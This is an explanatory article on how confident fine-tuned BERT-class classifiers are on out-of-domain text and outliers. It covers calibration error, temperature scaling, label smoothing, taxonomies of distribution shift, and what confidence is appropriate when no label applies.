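# Out-of-domain and outlier inputs in tests of fine-tuned language models' confidence

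## Fine-tuned classifiers, confidence and calibration

Researchers test the confidence of fine-tuned language models on out-of-domain inputs and outliers, two kinds of unfamiliar text. The models sort text into a fixed set of labels and output a probability with each answer. An out-of-domain input comes from a different source than the training data, but the task still applies to it, so a person can mark the answer right or wrong. An outlier lies outside the task, and none of the labels fits it. The tests check whether the probability drops when the text is unlike the training data.

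Most of the evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 language model, and its close relatives, which classify text rather than write it. These models are old by the standards of the field but still widely used. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of the base-sized BERT in March 2025. Demand for fixed-answer classification also continues. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announces the general release, in October 2026, of a service for questions with bounded answers, such as how to classify an input or where to route a request.

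### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A BERT-class classifier learns in two stages. The first, pre-training, needs no labels. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took ordinary prose (800 million words of books and 2,500 million of English Wikipedia), cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and hid some of them. The model has to fill the gaps. Given "my dog is hairy" with the last word hidden, it outputs a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, and training adjusts its weights so that "hairy" gets a larger share. This is masked language modelling. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

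L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | visible text),

where i runs over the hidden positions, averaged over many passages.

During pre-training, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. They replaced 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with a random word ("my dog is apple"), and left the other 10% unchanged. They didn't mask every selected token because the mask token never appears after pre-training, so always using it would create a mismatch between pre-training and later use.

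The useful product of this stage is a set of internal representations, called the pre-trained features. For every token, the base-sized model computes a list of 768 numbers that depends on the words to its left and right. Much of the later argument depends on what happens to these features.

The second stage is fine-tuning on a particular task. The running example here is paraphrase detection, which means deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The Quora Question Pairs dataset has about 363,000 training pairs from the question-and-answer site Quora, each labeled yes or no. "How do I start running?" and "What is a good way to take up running?" would be labeled yes. Both questions enter the model as one sequence, with a separator between them and a special marker at the front. The model computes 768 numbers at the front marker as a summary of the pair, and a new classification layer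 turns them into one score per label. With two labels, that layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with about 110 million in the model underneath.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a pair x with correct label y it is

L = −log q(y | x),

where q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and 0.99 costs 0.01. The cost never quite reaches zero, so a more extreme probability on a training example always brings a small gain, even when the answer is already right.

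In full fine-tuning, this loss changes all the weights, old and new. Fine-tuning is quick. Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data three times for each of their sentence-level tasks, and reported that any result in their paper took an hour or less on one specialised Google processor, compared with four days for pre-training. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) follow the same pattern in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, the central study on this subject. They took RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pre-trained for longer on more text, and fine-tuned it on the Quora pairs. They then examined its confidence on Quora questions, pairs of tweets and Wikipedia text.

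### From scores to confidence

The scores that leave the classification layer are called logits. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. With K labels and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of label k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose the model assigns a pair of questions a logit of 2 for "paraphrase" and −1 for "not a paraphrase". The exponentials are 7.39 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, 7.76, gives probabilities of 95% and 5%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding ten to both would not change them.

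The model's answer is the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, here 95%. The K probabilities add up to one, so their average is 1/K and the largest cannot be smaller than that. A two-label model's confidence is therefore never less than 50%, whatever the input, and a four-label model's is never less than 25%. Because the softmax divides all of the probability among the available labels, the paraphrase model will still split 100% between "paraphrase" and "not a paraphrase" when the input is a soup recipe.

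### Calibration and its measurement

A probability is useful as a probability only if it matches how often the answer is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Write Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

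If a model makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. If only 65 are right, the model is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident. BERT-style classifiers tend to be overconfident, according to the survey of earlier work in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026).

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very good at its task, while one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% is an excellent classifier but overconfident. Calibration also depends on the inputs, because it is defined as an average over a population of them, so a model may be calibrated on questions from Quora but not on tweets.

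No finite test set contains enough predictions at exactly 80.0% to check the definition directly, so researchers group predictions into bins of similar confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. With n predictions in M bins, where bin Bₘ holds |Bₘ| of them,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Here acc(Bₘ) is the share of predictions in bin Bₘ that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. For example, a model might make 100 predictions on question pairs. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 95%, and 54 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 70%, and 28 of those are right.

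| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points | 0.6 | 3 points |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0 points | 0.4 | 0 points |

The ECE is 3 percentage points, all of it from the more confident group. Some papers would write the same result as 0.03.

ECE drops the sign of the gap, so an ECE of 3 could equally come from an underconfident model. It also depends on the binning, as Rafe and Das (2026) point out in their review of work on calibration in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. If 31 of the 40 less confident predictions in the example were right instead of 28, their accuracy would be 77.5%, the gap would be 7.5 points, and the ECE would double to 6. But if all 100 predictions were in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 85%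 and the ECE would be zero, because overconfidence in one group would cancel underconfidence in the other. He and colleagues use ten bins and Guo and colleagues fifteen, so small differences between figures from different papers deserve little weight. The formula also needs acc(Bₘ), so ECE can be calculated only when someone can mark the answers.

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so Guo and colleagues print a confidence histogram above it to show how the predictions are distributed across the bins.

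### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Two simple remedies come up in nearly every study of the problem. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues brought into calibration, leaves the trained model as it is and divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax:

confidence = maxₖ exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

In the example with logits 2 and −1, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 95% to 82%, and a temperature of 3 lowers it to 73%. As T grows, the confidence falls towards its minimum of 1/K, while a T below 1 raises it. Temperature doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same. Practitioners choose T by minimising the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples held out from training.

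Temperature scaling applies one temperature to every prediction, so correcting one group's confidence can make another's worse. In the table above, a temperature of about 1.34 would lower the 95% group's confidence to its true accuracy of 90%, but it would also lower the 70% group's, which was already well calibrated, to about 65%. The ECE would fall from 3 points to roughly 1.9 and no further.

A more serious limit is that the method assumes the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the text the model will meet. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, also fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Quora pairs and found that the best temperature was 1.39 for Quora and 2.79 for Twitter. Someone with only Quora labels could not have found the second figure. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*,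 fine-tuned two multilingual models to recognise emotions in social-media posts. When they applied the models to datasets other than the one used for training, the ECE averaged 19.5 points for one model and 22.6 for the other. A temperature fitted on data from the original dataset reduced the error only to between 10 and 12 points. With labelled posts from the new dataset, which users seldom have in practice, it fell to about 6.

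Label smoothing acts earlier, during training. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced it for image recognition in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). Ordinary cross-entropy sets a target of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest, and no finite logits can reach that target, so training keeps pushing them apart. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the probability and spreads it evenly over all K labels:

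target for label k = (1 − ε) × [1 if k is correct, otherwise 0] + ε / K.

For the paraphrase task with ε = 0.1, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05. The loss on a training pair is lowest when the model gives the correct label a probability of 95%, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.9 between the logits. A wider gap increases the loss.

Desai and Durrett use a second version of the formula, as do He and colleagues. It puts 1 − α on the correct label and divides α among only the wrong labels. With two labels and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1, noticeably softer than those the original formula gives for the same α.

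Temperature scaling and label smoothing work about equally well on images. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, report that a network sorting pictures into 100 classes had an ECE of 15.0 points with neither method, 2.1 with temperature scaling and 2.4 with label smoothing. Smoothing is less reliable for fine-tuned language models. Desai and Durrett found that it raised RoBERTa's ECE on the Quora pairs from 2.3 to 6.1 points, but lowered it slightly on Twitter, from 9.6 to 8.9. The ECE on Quora probably rose because the model was right on 91% of the pairs, while the smoothed targets pulled its confidence to 90% at most. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) studies the method in large language models, whose calibration fine-tuning can also damage.

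### Confidence as a warning

Calibration matters because people and software act on a model's confidence. Rafe and Das describe the common arrangement, which they call a decision gate, in which a program accepts the model's answer if the confidence reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or a person. He et al. give a medical example, in which a model infers a disease from a description of symptoms and low confidence helps a doctor find and correct wrong predictions.

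With a confidence threshold of 90% on the 100 question pairs from the table, the program acts on 60 answers, 6 of them wrong, and sends the other 40 to a human moderator, who may catch the 12 errors among them. The threshold works, though imperfectly. If the pairs come from another site, and the model is right on only 60 of 100 but still reports 95% confidence on every one, the program acts on all 100 answers, including the 40 errors, and sends none to the moderator.

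The harm here comes from the model's high confidence rather than from the drop in accuracy. If its confidence had been 60%, the gate would have sent every pair to the moderator, which is slow but safe. A user who relies on low confidence as a warning gets none when the model is confidently wrong, and wrong answers are most likely on unfamiliar text.

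## How in-domain, out-of-domain and outlier inputs are told apart

A test that mixes out-of-domain inputs with outliers is hard to interpret, because only the out-of-domain inputs have right answers. He et al. kept the two separate. In their test of the Quora model, the in-domain inputs are unseen Quora pairs, the out-of-domain inputs are pairs of tweets, and the outliers are Wikipedia passages.

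### The test sets

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has about 400,000 pairs. *Paraphrase Types for Generation and Detection* (2023) calls it one of the largest and most established paraphrase datasets. He et al. set aside roughly 20,000 pairs each for validation and testing.

The tweets come from a dataset that later papers call TwitterPPDB. To build it, Lan, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases*, followed 22 English news accounts on Twitter and gathered tweets that linked to the same article. People who share a link often restate the headline, so matching links is an easy way to find likely paraphrases. For the headline "Samsung halts production of its Galaxy Note 7 as battery problems linger", a tweet reporting that Samsung had "temporarily suspended production" is a paraphrase, but a joke about the same news ("if we don't build it, it won't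 explode") is not. The task is the one the model learned on Quora, but the sentences are mostly statements instead of questions and are full of hashtags, usernames and odd spellings.

The Wikipedia text comes from WikiText-103, a dataset for testing how well models predict the next word. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced it. Its training set has 28,475 articles and about 103 million tokens, all from articles that meet Wikipedia's criteria for "Good" or "Featured" status. The dataset has no paraphrase labels, and its text is not arranged in pairs of sentences to compare.

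He and colleagues also used two other tasks, each with an in-domain and an out-of-domain dataset. They took the dataset pairs and the split into training and test data from Desai and Durrett.

| Task | Labels | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | 2 | QQP | TwitterPPDB |
| Natural language inference | 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
| Commonsense reasoning | 4 | SWAG | HellaSwag |

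In natural language inference, the model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The premise "A mountain biker rides up a hill on a red bicycle" entails "someone is outdoors", contradicts "the bicycle is blue" and is neutral towards "the rider is training for a race". SNLI and MNLI share this format, but MNLI draws on a wider range of writing.

In SWAG, the model reads a caption from a video and picks the real next caption from four options. After "A woman sits at a piano," the right choice is "She sets her fingers on the keys." A language model wrote the three wrong options. HellaSwag has the same format with longer and more difficult material.

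Desai and Durrett chose tasks on which accuracy falls substantially outside the training domain, rather than sentiment analysis, the usual choice for studies of this kind. A typical change of source may therefore reduce accuracy less than these three pairings do.

### Two questions that sort inputs

Most inputs can be classified by whether one of the model's labels applies and whether the text comes from the same source as the training data. These two criteria give four combinations.

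| | Same source as the training data | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| **A label applies** | In-domain input: two new Quora questions | Out-of-domain input: two tweets about one news story |
| **No label applies** | Unseen class: an article on a topic left out of training | Outlier: a Wikipedia passage given to a paraphrase model |

*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) includes tests on unseen classes, which He and colleagues did not run. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the first 15 categories of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of articles in 20 categories, and tested it on the other five. The test articles are the same kind of writing as the training articles, but none of the model's 15 labels is right for them. They built two more tests in the same way, leaving out 34 of 134 categories of scientific articles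 and 2 of 10 categories of questions from Yahoo Answers. They also tested on outliers, for example by giving sentences from film reviews to the model trained on newsgroups.

Whether an input is in-domain, out-of-domain or an outlier depends on the model as well as the text. A pair of tweets about Samsung is out-of-domain for the paraphrase model, but it would be an outlier for a model that sorts symptoms into diseases. Training a model on more labels can also make an out-of-domain input in-domain. If Kong and colleagues had trained on all 20 categories, the articles in the last five would have been in-domain.

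Difference in source is a matter of degree. Two collections of film reviews may differ only in the length of the reviews, while a film review and a tweet differ in almost every way. Desai and Durrett point out that methods for detecting out-of-domain text assume a "discrete notion of domain", whereas calibration can be measured even when domains have no clear boundaries.

The question about labels is usually easier to answer, except when one label is a catch-all. "Not a paraphrase" arguably covers everything that isn't a pair of equivalent sentences. Two unrelated Wikipedia sentences, entered as a pair, would be a valid non-paraphrase, and the model could classify them correctly. The WikiText passages count as outliers because they are running prose with no pair to judge, but someone could still argue that "not a paraphrase" is true of them. Newsgroup categories are less open to dispute because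 none of them means "anything else".

One cell of the table is also empty because paraphrase detection has a catch-all label. Every pair of questions is either a paraphrase or not, so the task has no unseen classes.

### Semantic, background and task shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, sort inputs by their features instead of their source. They assume that any representation φ(x) of a text x splits into semantic features s and background features b, which vary independently:

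φ(x) = [s; b], with p(x) = p(s) × p(b).

What separates the two is their relation to the label. For every label y,

p(b | y) = p(b), but p(s | y) ≠ p(s).

In film reviews, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features because positive reviews use them more often than negative ones do. "Movie" is a background feature because positive and negative reviews use it equally often. Knowing that a review is positive therefore changes which semantic features one should expect in it, but not which background features.

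A background shift mainly changes the distribution of b. For example, book reviews on Goodreads use "book" where film reviews on IMDB use "movie", but the words of praise are much the same. A semantic shift mainly changes the distribution of s, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Many real shifts involve both changes, and Arora and colleagues classify each shift by whichever is more prominent.

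The split has a consequence for confidence. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y) = p(b | y) p(s | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y).

The last step drops p(b | y) because it equals p(b), which is the same for every label and so cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. An ideal classifier would therefore give a film review and a book review the same label probabilities if their semantic features matched, and a pure background shift would not change its confidence.

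Arora and colleagues tested this on real models. They compared how well two measures separate familiar from unfamiliar text: RoBERTa's confidence, and perplexity, which measures how improbable the words are under a language model trained on the familiar text. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a measure correctly ranks one random familiar input and one random unfamiliar input, where guessing gives 50%. On news categories left out of training, confidence reached 78.9% and perplexity 60.2%. When the text changed from IMDB reviews to Yelp reviews of businesses, confidence reached 67.1% and perplexity 77.9%. Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 changes of domain they tried. Confidence was still above 50% in most of them, so it is somewhat sensitive to background, although trained classifiers are not ideal and these changes did not alter background alone.

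Background shift corresponds roughly to out-of-domain inputs, and unseen classes are the standard case of semantic shift. However, Arora and colleagues also classify film reviews that people had edited slightly to reverse the opinion as semantic shift. Those reviews still have a right label, so semantic shift does not always mean that the model has no right answer. For measuring calibration, whether an input has a right label is more useful to know than which kind of shift it shows, because without a right label nobody can mark the model's answer.

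Arora and colleagues acknowledge that assuming semantic and background features separate cleanly is also a simplification. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. Changing the topic from films to cars therefore changes the meaning of a semantic feature as well as the background.

### The case for testing on outliers

Neither of these shifts covers inputs meant for a different task. Arora and colleagues call that case task shift and leave it out, arguing that it is rare in practice because users usually know what a model is for. They also criticise earlier studies for pairing datasets arbitrarily, for example by testing a sentiment classifier on text written for natural language inference. Most of what He and colleagues call outliers would count as task shift.

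The argument is strongest when a person types into a clearly marked box. Many classifiers instead receive their inputs from other software, which may pass on an error page instead of an article or a signature instead of a message. Nobody looks at this text before the model classifies it. Even if such inputs are rare, a system that handles millions of inputs will receive them regularly.

Outliers also make a cleaner test, because they have no correct label and so accuracy can't justify high confidence on them. High confidence on out-of-domain text may be justified, because the model may be right. A classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on IMDB reviews was right on 95.5% of new IMDB reviews and 95.4% of Yelp reviews, so remaining confident on Yelp would be justified. Testing on outliers also requires no annotators.

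A test on outlier inputs cannot show how often outliers occur in practice. A good result on Wikipedia passages also would not guarantee a good result on subtler cases. Kong and colleagues included unseen classes from the same source as the training data because these classes are harder to detect than text from elsewhere.

### Hard cases

HellaSwag is out-of-domain by the definition used here because the labels apply, as people choose the right ending 95.6% of the time. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) deliberately made it much harder for models than SWAG, using a procedure called adversarial filtering. A language model writes many wrong endings for each opening. The researchers train BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, on part of the data to tell real endings from machine-written ones. In the rest of the data, they replace the wrong endings that BERT spots easily with ones it mistakes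 for real. They then divide the data afresh and repeat until BERT's accuracy stops falling. Finally, people remove machine-written endings that seem realistic.

*SWAG* (2018) also filtered its endings, but it used simple models that picked up on style, such as one that averaged the words of an ending. BERT-Large, a much stronger model, chose the right ending 86.7% of the time after training on SWAG, and 74.8% of the time when Zellers and colleagues removed the opening. To do that well without the opening, it must have been relying largely on signs of machine writing.

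Published accuracies suggest that models trained on SWAG score low on HellaSwag mostly because its questions are hard, and less because the dataset has changed. Guessing gives 25% on HellaSwag. A BERT-Large trained on SWAG scores 34.6%, which is 52 points below its score on SWAG. A BERT-Large trained on HellaSwag itself scores only 46.7% on the same validation questions, so training on the matching dataset recovers only about 12 of the 52 points. A gap between confidence and accuracy on HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliar text.

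HellaSwag's source is also only partly new. About 25,000 of its 70,000 openings come from a collection of video captions that SWAG also used, and the rest come from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

TwitterPPDB raises a different problem, because its labels may be wrong. Desai and Durrett write that tweets count as paraphrases if they share a link, which would make the labels very noisy. But Lan and colleagues say they used shared links only to find candidates for their main corpus of 51,524 pairs. Six paid workers then judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. When the researchers collected paraphrases automatically instead, only about 70% were genuine. Some labels in the later tests may not have come from the workers, since Desai and Durrett's three splits add up to 56,787 pairs, more than the workers labelled.

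Even the workers' labels contain errors. An expert independently labelled 300 of the pairs. The expert agreed with 87% of the workers' paraphrase labels, and the workers found 79% of the pairs that the expert called paraphrases. These figures and the reported agreement score (a Cohen's kappa of 0.739) imply that the expert and the workers disagreed on about 12% of the 300 pairs.

Label errors on that scale can make a model look overconfident. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, reporting 95% confidence on tweet pairs and getting 95% of them right. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, its answers match the labels on only 86% of the pairs (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), so it appears overconfident by nine percentage points. Label noise could account for a good part of the gap on TwitterPPDB, though not necessarily all of it.

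Datasets with the same label names can also differ in what they count as a paraphrase. *Improving Large-scale Paraphrase Acquisition and Generation* (Dou, Jiang and Xu, 2022) compares "A tsunami hit Haiti" with a sentence saying that 303 people died because of the tsunami. Someone tracking the news would count the two as equivalent, but someone training a model to rewrite sentences would not, because the second adds a fact. Dou and colleagues labelled one set of tweets loosely and another strictly. On the strict test set, a model trained on the strict labels was right 84.6% of the time, and one trained on the loose labels was right 69.8% of the time, despite having about 20 times as many training pairs. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the strict set contains only pairs that a model trained on the loose labels had already classified as paraphrases.

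Dou and colleagues also sampled the pairs that Lan and colleagues collected in late 2016 and early 2017, and found that 63% concerned politics. Results on TwitterPPDB therefore come largely from tweets about one American election.

News text given to a sentiment classifier is even harder to categorize. Suppose the classifier was trained on film reviews and has two labels, positive and negative. A report that a factory will close is bad news, but the reporter may express no opinion. If the labels describe the writer's attitude, neither applies and the report is an outlier. If they describe how welcome the events are, "negative" is correct and the report is out-of-domain. An opinion column would have a correct label under either reading. Adding a third label, "neutral", would give the factory report a correct label even if the labels describe the writer's attitude.

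To tell out-of-domain inputs from outliers, testers can give several annotators a sample of the text with the original labelling instructions and an extra option, "none of these". Inputs that the annotators agree belong under one of the original labels are out-of-domain, and inputs they mark "none of these" are outliers. A dataset such as a newspaper archive usually contains both, so testers have to sort it text by text.

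### Familiar to the task or to the encoder

A fine-tuned classifier has learned from both pre-training text and labelled examples, and an input may resemble one but not the other. He and colleagues describe WikiText-103 as "one of the corpora in the pre-training phase", and BERT and RoBERTa were both trained partly on English Wikipedia. A WikiText passage therefore differs from the labelled examples used for paraphrase detection but resembles text on which the encoder, the large network beneath the classification layer, was pre-trained.

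The paraphrase task applies to tweets, but their hashtags and clipped phrases have little in common with encyclopedia articles or books.

He and colleagues use a second set of outliers, from a collection of books called BookCorpus, because one of the methods they tested trains on WikiText-103 again during fine-tuning, so WikiText passages would no longer be new to the resulting model. BookCorpus was also part of the pre-training text, so the encoder had already learned to model the sort of prose found in both sets. Lack of experience with such prose therefore cannot explain any overconfidence the fine-tuned model shows on them. The results also don't show how the model would treat text unlike that used in either pre-training or fine-tuning, such as raw machine output.

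### What other authors call these inputs

The literature has no agreed names for these kinds of input. Kong and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" only for data that belongs to none of the training classes, which excludes the tweets. Arora and colleagues use the term for changes of domain and unseen classes, but leave out other tasks. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that several research fields had worked separately on much the same problem and used their names for it interchangeably. They say "open-set recognition" usually means leaving some classes of a dataset out of training, as with the newsgroups, while "out-of-distribution detection" usually involves a different dataset.

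"Outlier" also has an older statistical sense. Salehi and colleagues quote a 1969 definition in which outliers "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". A very odd pair of Quora questions would fit that definition, but it counts as in-domain here because it has a correct label and comes from the same source as the training data.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that does not alter the relation between input and label, and "semantic shift" for the appearance of new classes. The table shows how four of these works would name the three kinds of unfamiliar input.

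| Work | A label applies, new source | Unseen class, same source | Outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Not covered | Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
| Arora and colleagues | Background shift | Semantic shift | Task shift, set aside |
| He and colleagues | Out-of-domain | Not tested | Outlier |
| Jaziri and colleagues | Covariate shift | Semantic shift | Semantic shift |

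Jaziri and colleagues argue that the distinction still matters after an input is detected, because the right response depends on the kind of input. Someone who finds that a paraphrase model is receiving tweets might label some and retrain the model, but if it is receiving encyclopedia articles, they should look for the fault that sends the articles to the model.

Most detectors give each input a single score, such as the model's confidence. In tests on small photographs, Jaziri and colleagues found that these scores separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones well, but that different kinds of unfamiliar image received overlapping scores. They also proved that, for almost any single score, different populations of inputs can produce the same distribution of scores. Their experiments used images and tabular data, not text, but the proof does not depend on the type of data. If tweets and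 Wikipedia passages produced the same distribution of confidence, no confidence threshold could tell them apart.

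## What confidence is right when no label is right

On out-of-domain inputs, a model's average confidence should equal its accuracy. The RoBERTa model that He and colleagues fine-tuned on Quora pairs was right on 86% of the tweet pairs, so its confidence on them should average 86%. Any higher average is overconfidence.

Accuracy is not a usable reference for confidence on outliers. If no label is right, accuracy is zero at every confidence level, so a perfectly calibrated model would report 0% confidence. But a model's highest softmax probability across K labels cannot be below 1/K. By this standard, a two-label model is at least 50 points overconfident on every outlier and a 15-label model at least 6.7 points, regardless of training. Judging overconfidence therefore requires another reference level, and researchers have proposed several.

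### An even split between the labels

Kong and colleagues make the even split part of their definition of calibration. For inputs that belong to none of the training classes, they require

P(Y = j) = 1/K for every label j from 1 to K,

which they describe as the model's way of saying "I don't know". Y has to stand for the model's output here, since the true label is not among the K.

A uniform prediction over K labels has a confidence of 1/K. This is the closest a softmax can get to 0%, and any threshold above 1/K will catch it. A uniform prediction also limits the loss if someone later insists that one of the labels is correct. With two labels, an even split has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 whichever label they pick, while a 99% prediction has a loss of 4.6 if they pick the other one.

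However, the right confidence is 1/K, where K is the number of labels, so it varies between models. A confidence of 60% is 10 points too high for a paraphrase model with two labels and 53 points too high for a model with 15 topics, which makes gaps from different models hard to compare. Random variation can also only raise confidence above 1/K, so every real model will look at least slightly overconfident.

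An even split is also ambiguous, because a model should give about 50% to a borderline pair of Quora questions on which people disagree. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "label uncertainty", which is doubt about which label is right, from doubt about whether the input belongs to the task at all. The paper tested image classifiers on familiar photographs to which several labels applied. Measures of uncertainty separated these from photographs of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

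### The class frequencies of the training set

Someone who had to guess a label without seeing the input would do best to follow the proportions in the training data. If a share πₖ of the training examples has label k, a fixed prediction q has an average loss of

−Σₖ πₖ log qₖ,

which is lowest when q equals π. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this the optimal constant solution and describe it as "maximally cautious". They also found that networks' predictions often drift towards it as inputs grow less familiar.

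The two standards differ for the Quora model. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019) counts 255,027 non-duplicates among 404,290 labelled pairs, or 63%. The right answer to an outlier would then be "not a paraphrase" at 63% confidence, instead of 50% for each label. This lowers the average training loss only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66. The two standards give the same answer when the classes are the same size, as they are for the Yahoo Answers model that Kong and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from each of ten categories.

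Class frequencies are a flawed standard for confidence because they partly reflect how someone collected the data. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language tasks that includes the Quora pairs, notes that the balance of labels in its Quora test set differs from that in training. Among all possible pairs of questions on a site, almost none are paraphrases, so if a training set had that balance, the "cautious" confidence would be nearly 100%. A model trained on it could label a soup recipe "not a paraphrase" with 99% confidence, which would pass a 90% threshold and still meet the standard.

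Class frequencies are also evidence about an input only if the input comes from a population with those frequencies. Kang and colleagues assume that the inputs change while the rule linking them to labels stays the same. That assumption holds for tweets given to a paraphrase model but not for encyclopedia articles, so their argument for the standard suits out-of-domain inputs better than outliers.

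### Refusing to answer

A third option is to let the system decline to answer. Kang and colleagues trained some of their models to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a label has probability p of being right, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 80%. On an outlier every label earns −4, so abstaining is best, and we can conclude this without deciding what confidence would be right.

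One way to build in refusal is to add a class, such as a third label, "anything else", in a classifier of cats and dogs. That label is the right answer for an outlier, so high confidence in it is correct, and testers can calculate ECE in the usual way. Li and colleagues call this the most natural repair, but found that it works only when the outliers used in training resemble the ones that arrive later. They trained a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but failed on hamsters and mice, which were closer to the two main classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about an extra output trained to flag outliers.

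In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) prove that an extra class can stop any original label's probability from approaching 100% as an input moves endlessly far from the training data. Ordinary logits are weighted sums of a network's features. The extra class's logit is computed from the squares of the features, with positive weights, so it outgrows the others as the features get larger. The proof adds little for BERT-class models because, as Rashid and colleagues point out, networks with layer normalisation, such as BERT and RoBERTa, already have bounded logits. Bounded logits can still produce overconfidence on a Wikipedia passage, since a gap of 4.6 between two logits is enough for 99% confidence.

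The other way to refuse is a separate detector, which estimates the chance that an input belongs to the task. The probability that the input belongs and has label y is

p(in | x) × p(y | x, in).

If the detector gives a passage a 10% chance of being in-domain and the classifier gives "paraphrase" 99%, multiplying them gives "paraphrase" a probability of 9.9%. The classifier's 99% is a conditional probability, the chance that "paraphrase" is right if either label fits the text. That figure may be reasonable, and the detector's low score keeps anyone from acting on it. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that a simple detector of this kind works well if it is trained together with the classifier.

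The same two quantities appear when researchers train a single classifier to give an even split on sample outliers, a method called outlier exposure. If the training data contain outliers in the proportion that occurs in use, the output with the lowest expected loss is

q(y | x) = p(in | x) × p(y | x, in) + (1 − p(in | x)) / K.

In the example, that gives "paraphrase" about 55%. The even split is a way to represent a refusal in a model that has no label for it.

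| Standard | Quora paraphrase model | Yahoo model with ten topics |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% for each label | 10% for each label |
| Class frequencies | 63% for "not a paraphrase" | 10% for each label |
| Extra class | Near 100% for "none" | Near 100% for "none" |
| Separate detector | Any, if the detector rejects the input | Any, if the detector rejects the input |

Most BERT-class classifiers have neither an extra class nor a detector for inputs that fit none of their labels. Users read the softmax output of these classifiers as an unconditional probability, and the most sensible reference for them is equal probability on every label, provided that every label really is false.

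### Does the argument hold for paraphrases?

He and colleagues write that a model should "ideally" be uncertain about outliers that differ greatly from its training data, but do not argue the point. Unfamiliarity alone is a weak reason. A person who has read only film reviews can still tell that a furious restaurant review is negative. Li and colleagues add that a model's uncertainty about its own weights shrinks as training data accumulate, even though outliers remain just as foreign to the task. A better argument starts from the labels:

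1. None of the model's labels is true of the input.
2. Confidence in a label should reflect the chance that the label is true.
3. The input gives no more reason to choose one label than another.
4. A model that must still divide 100% among its labels should therefore divide it evenly.

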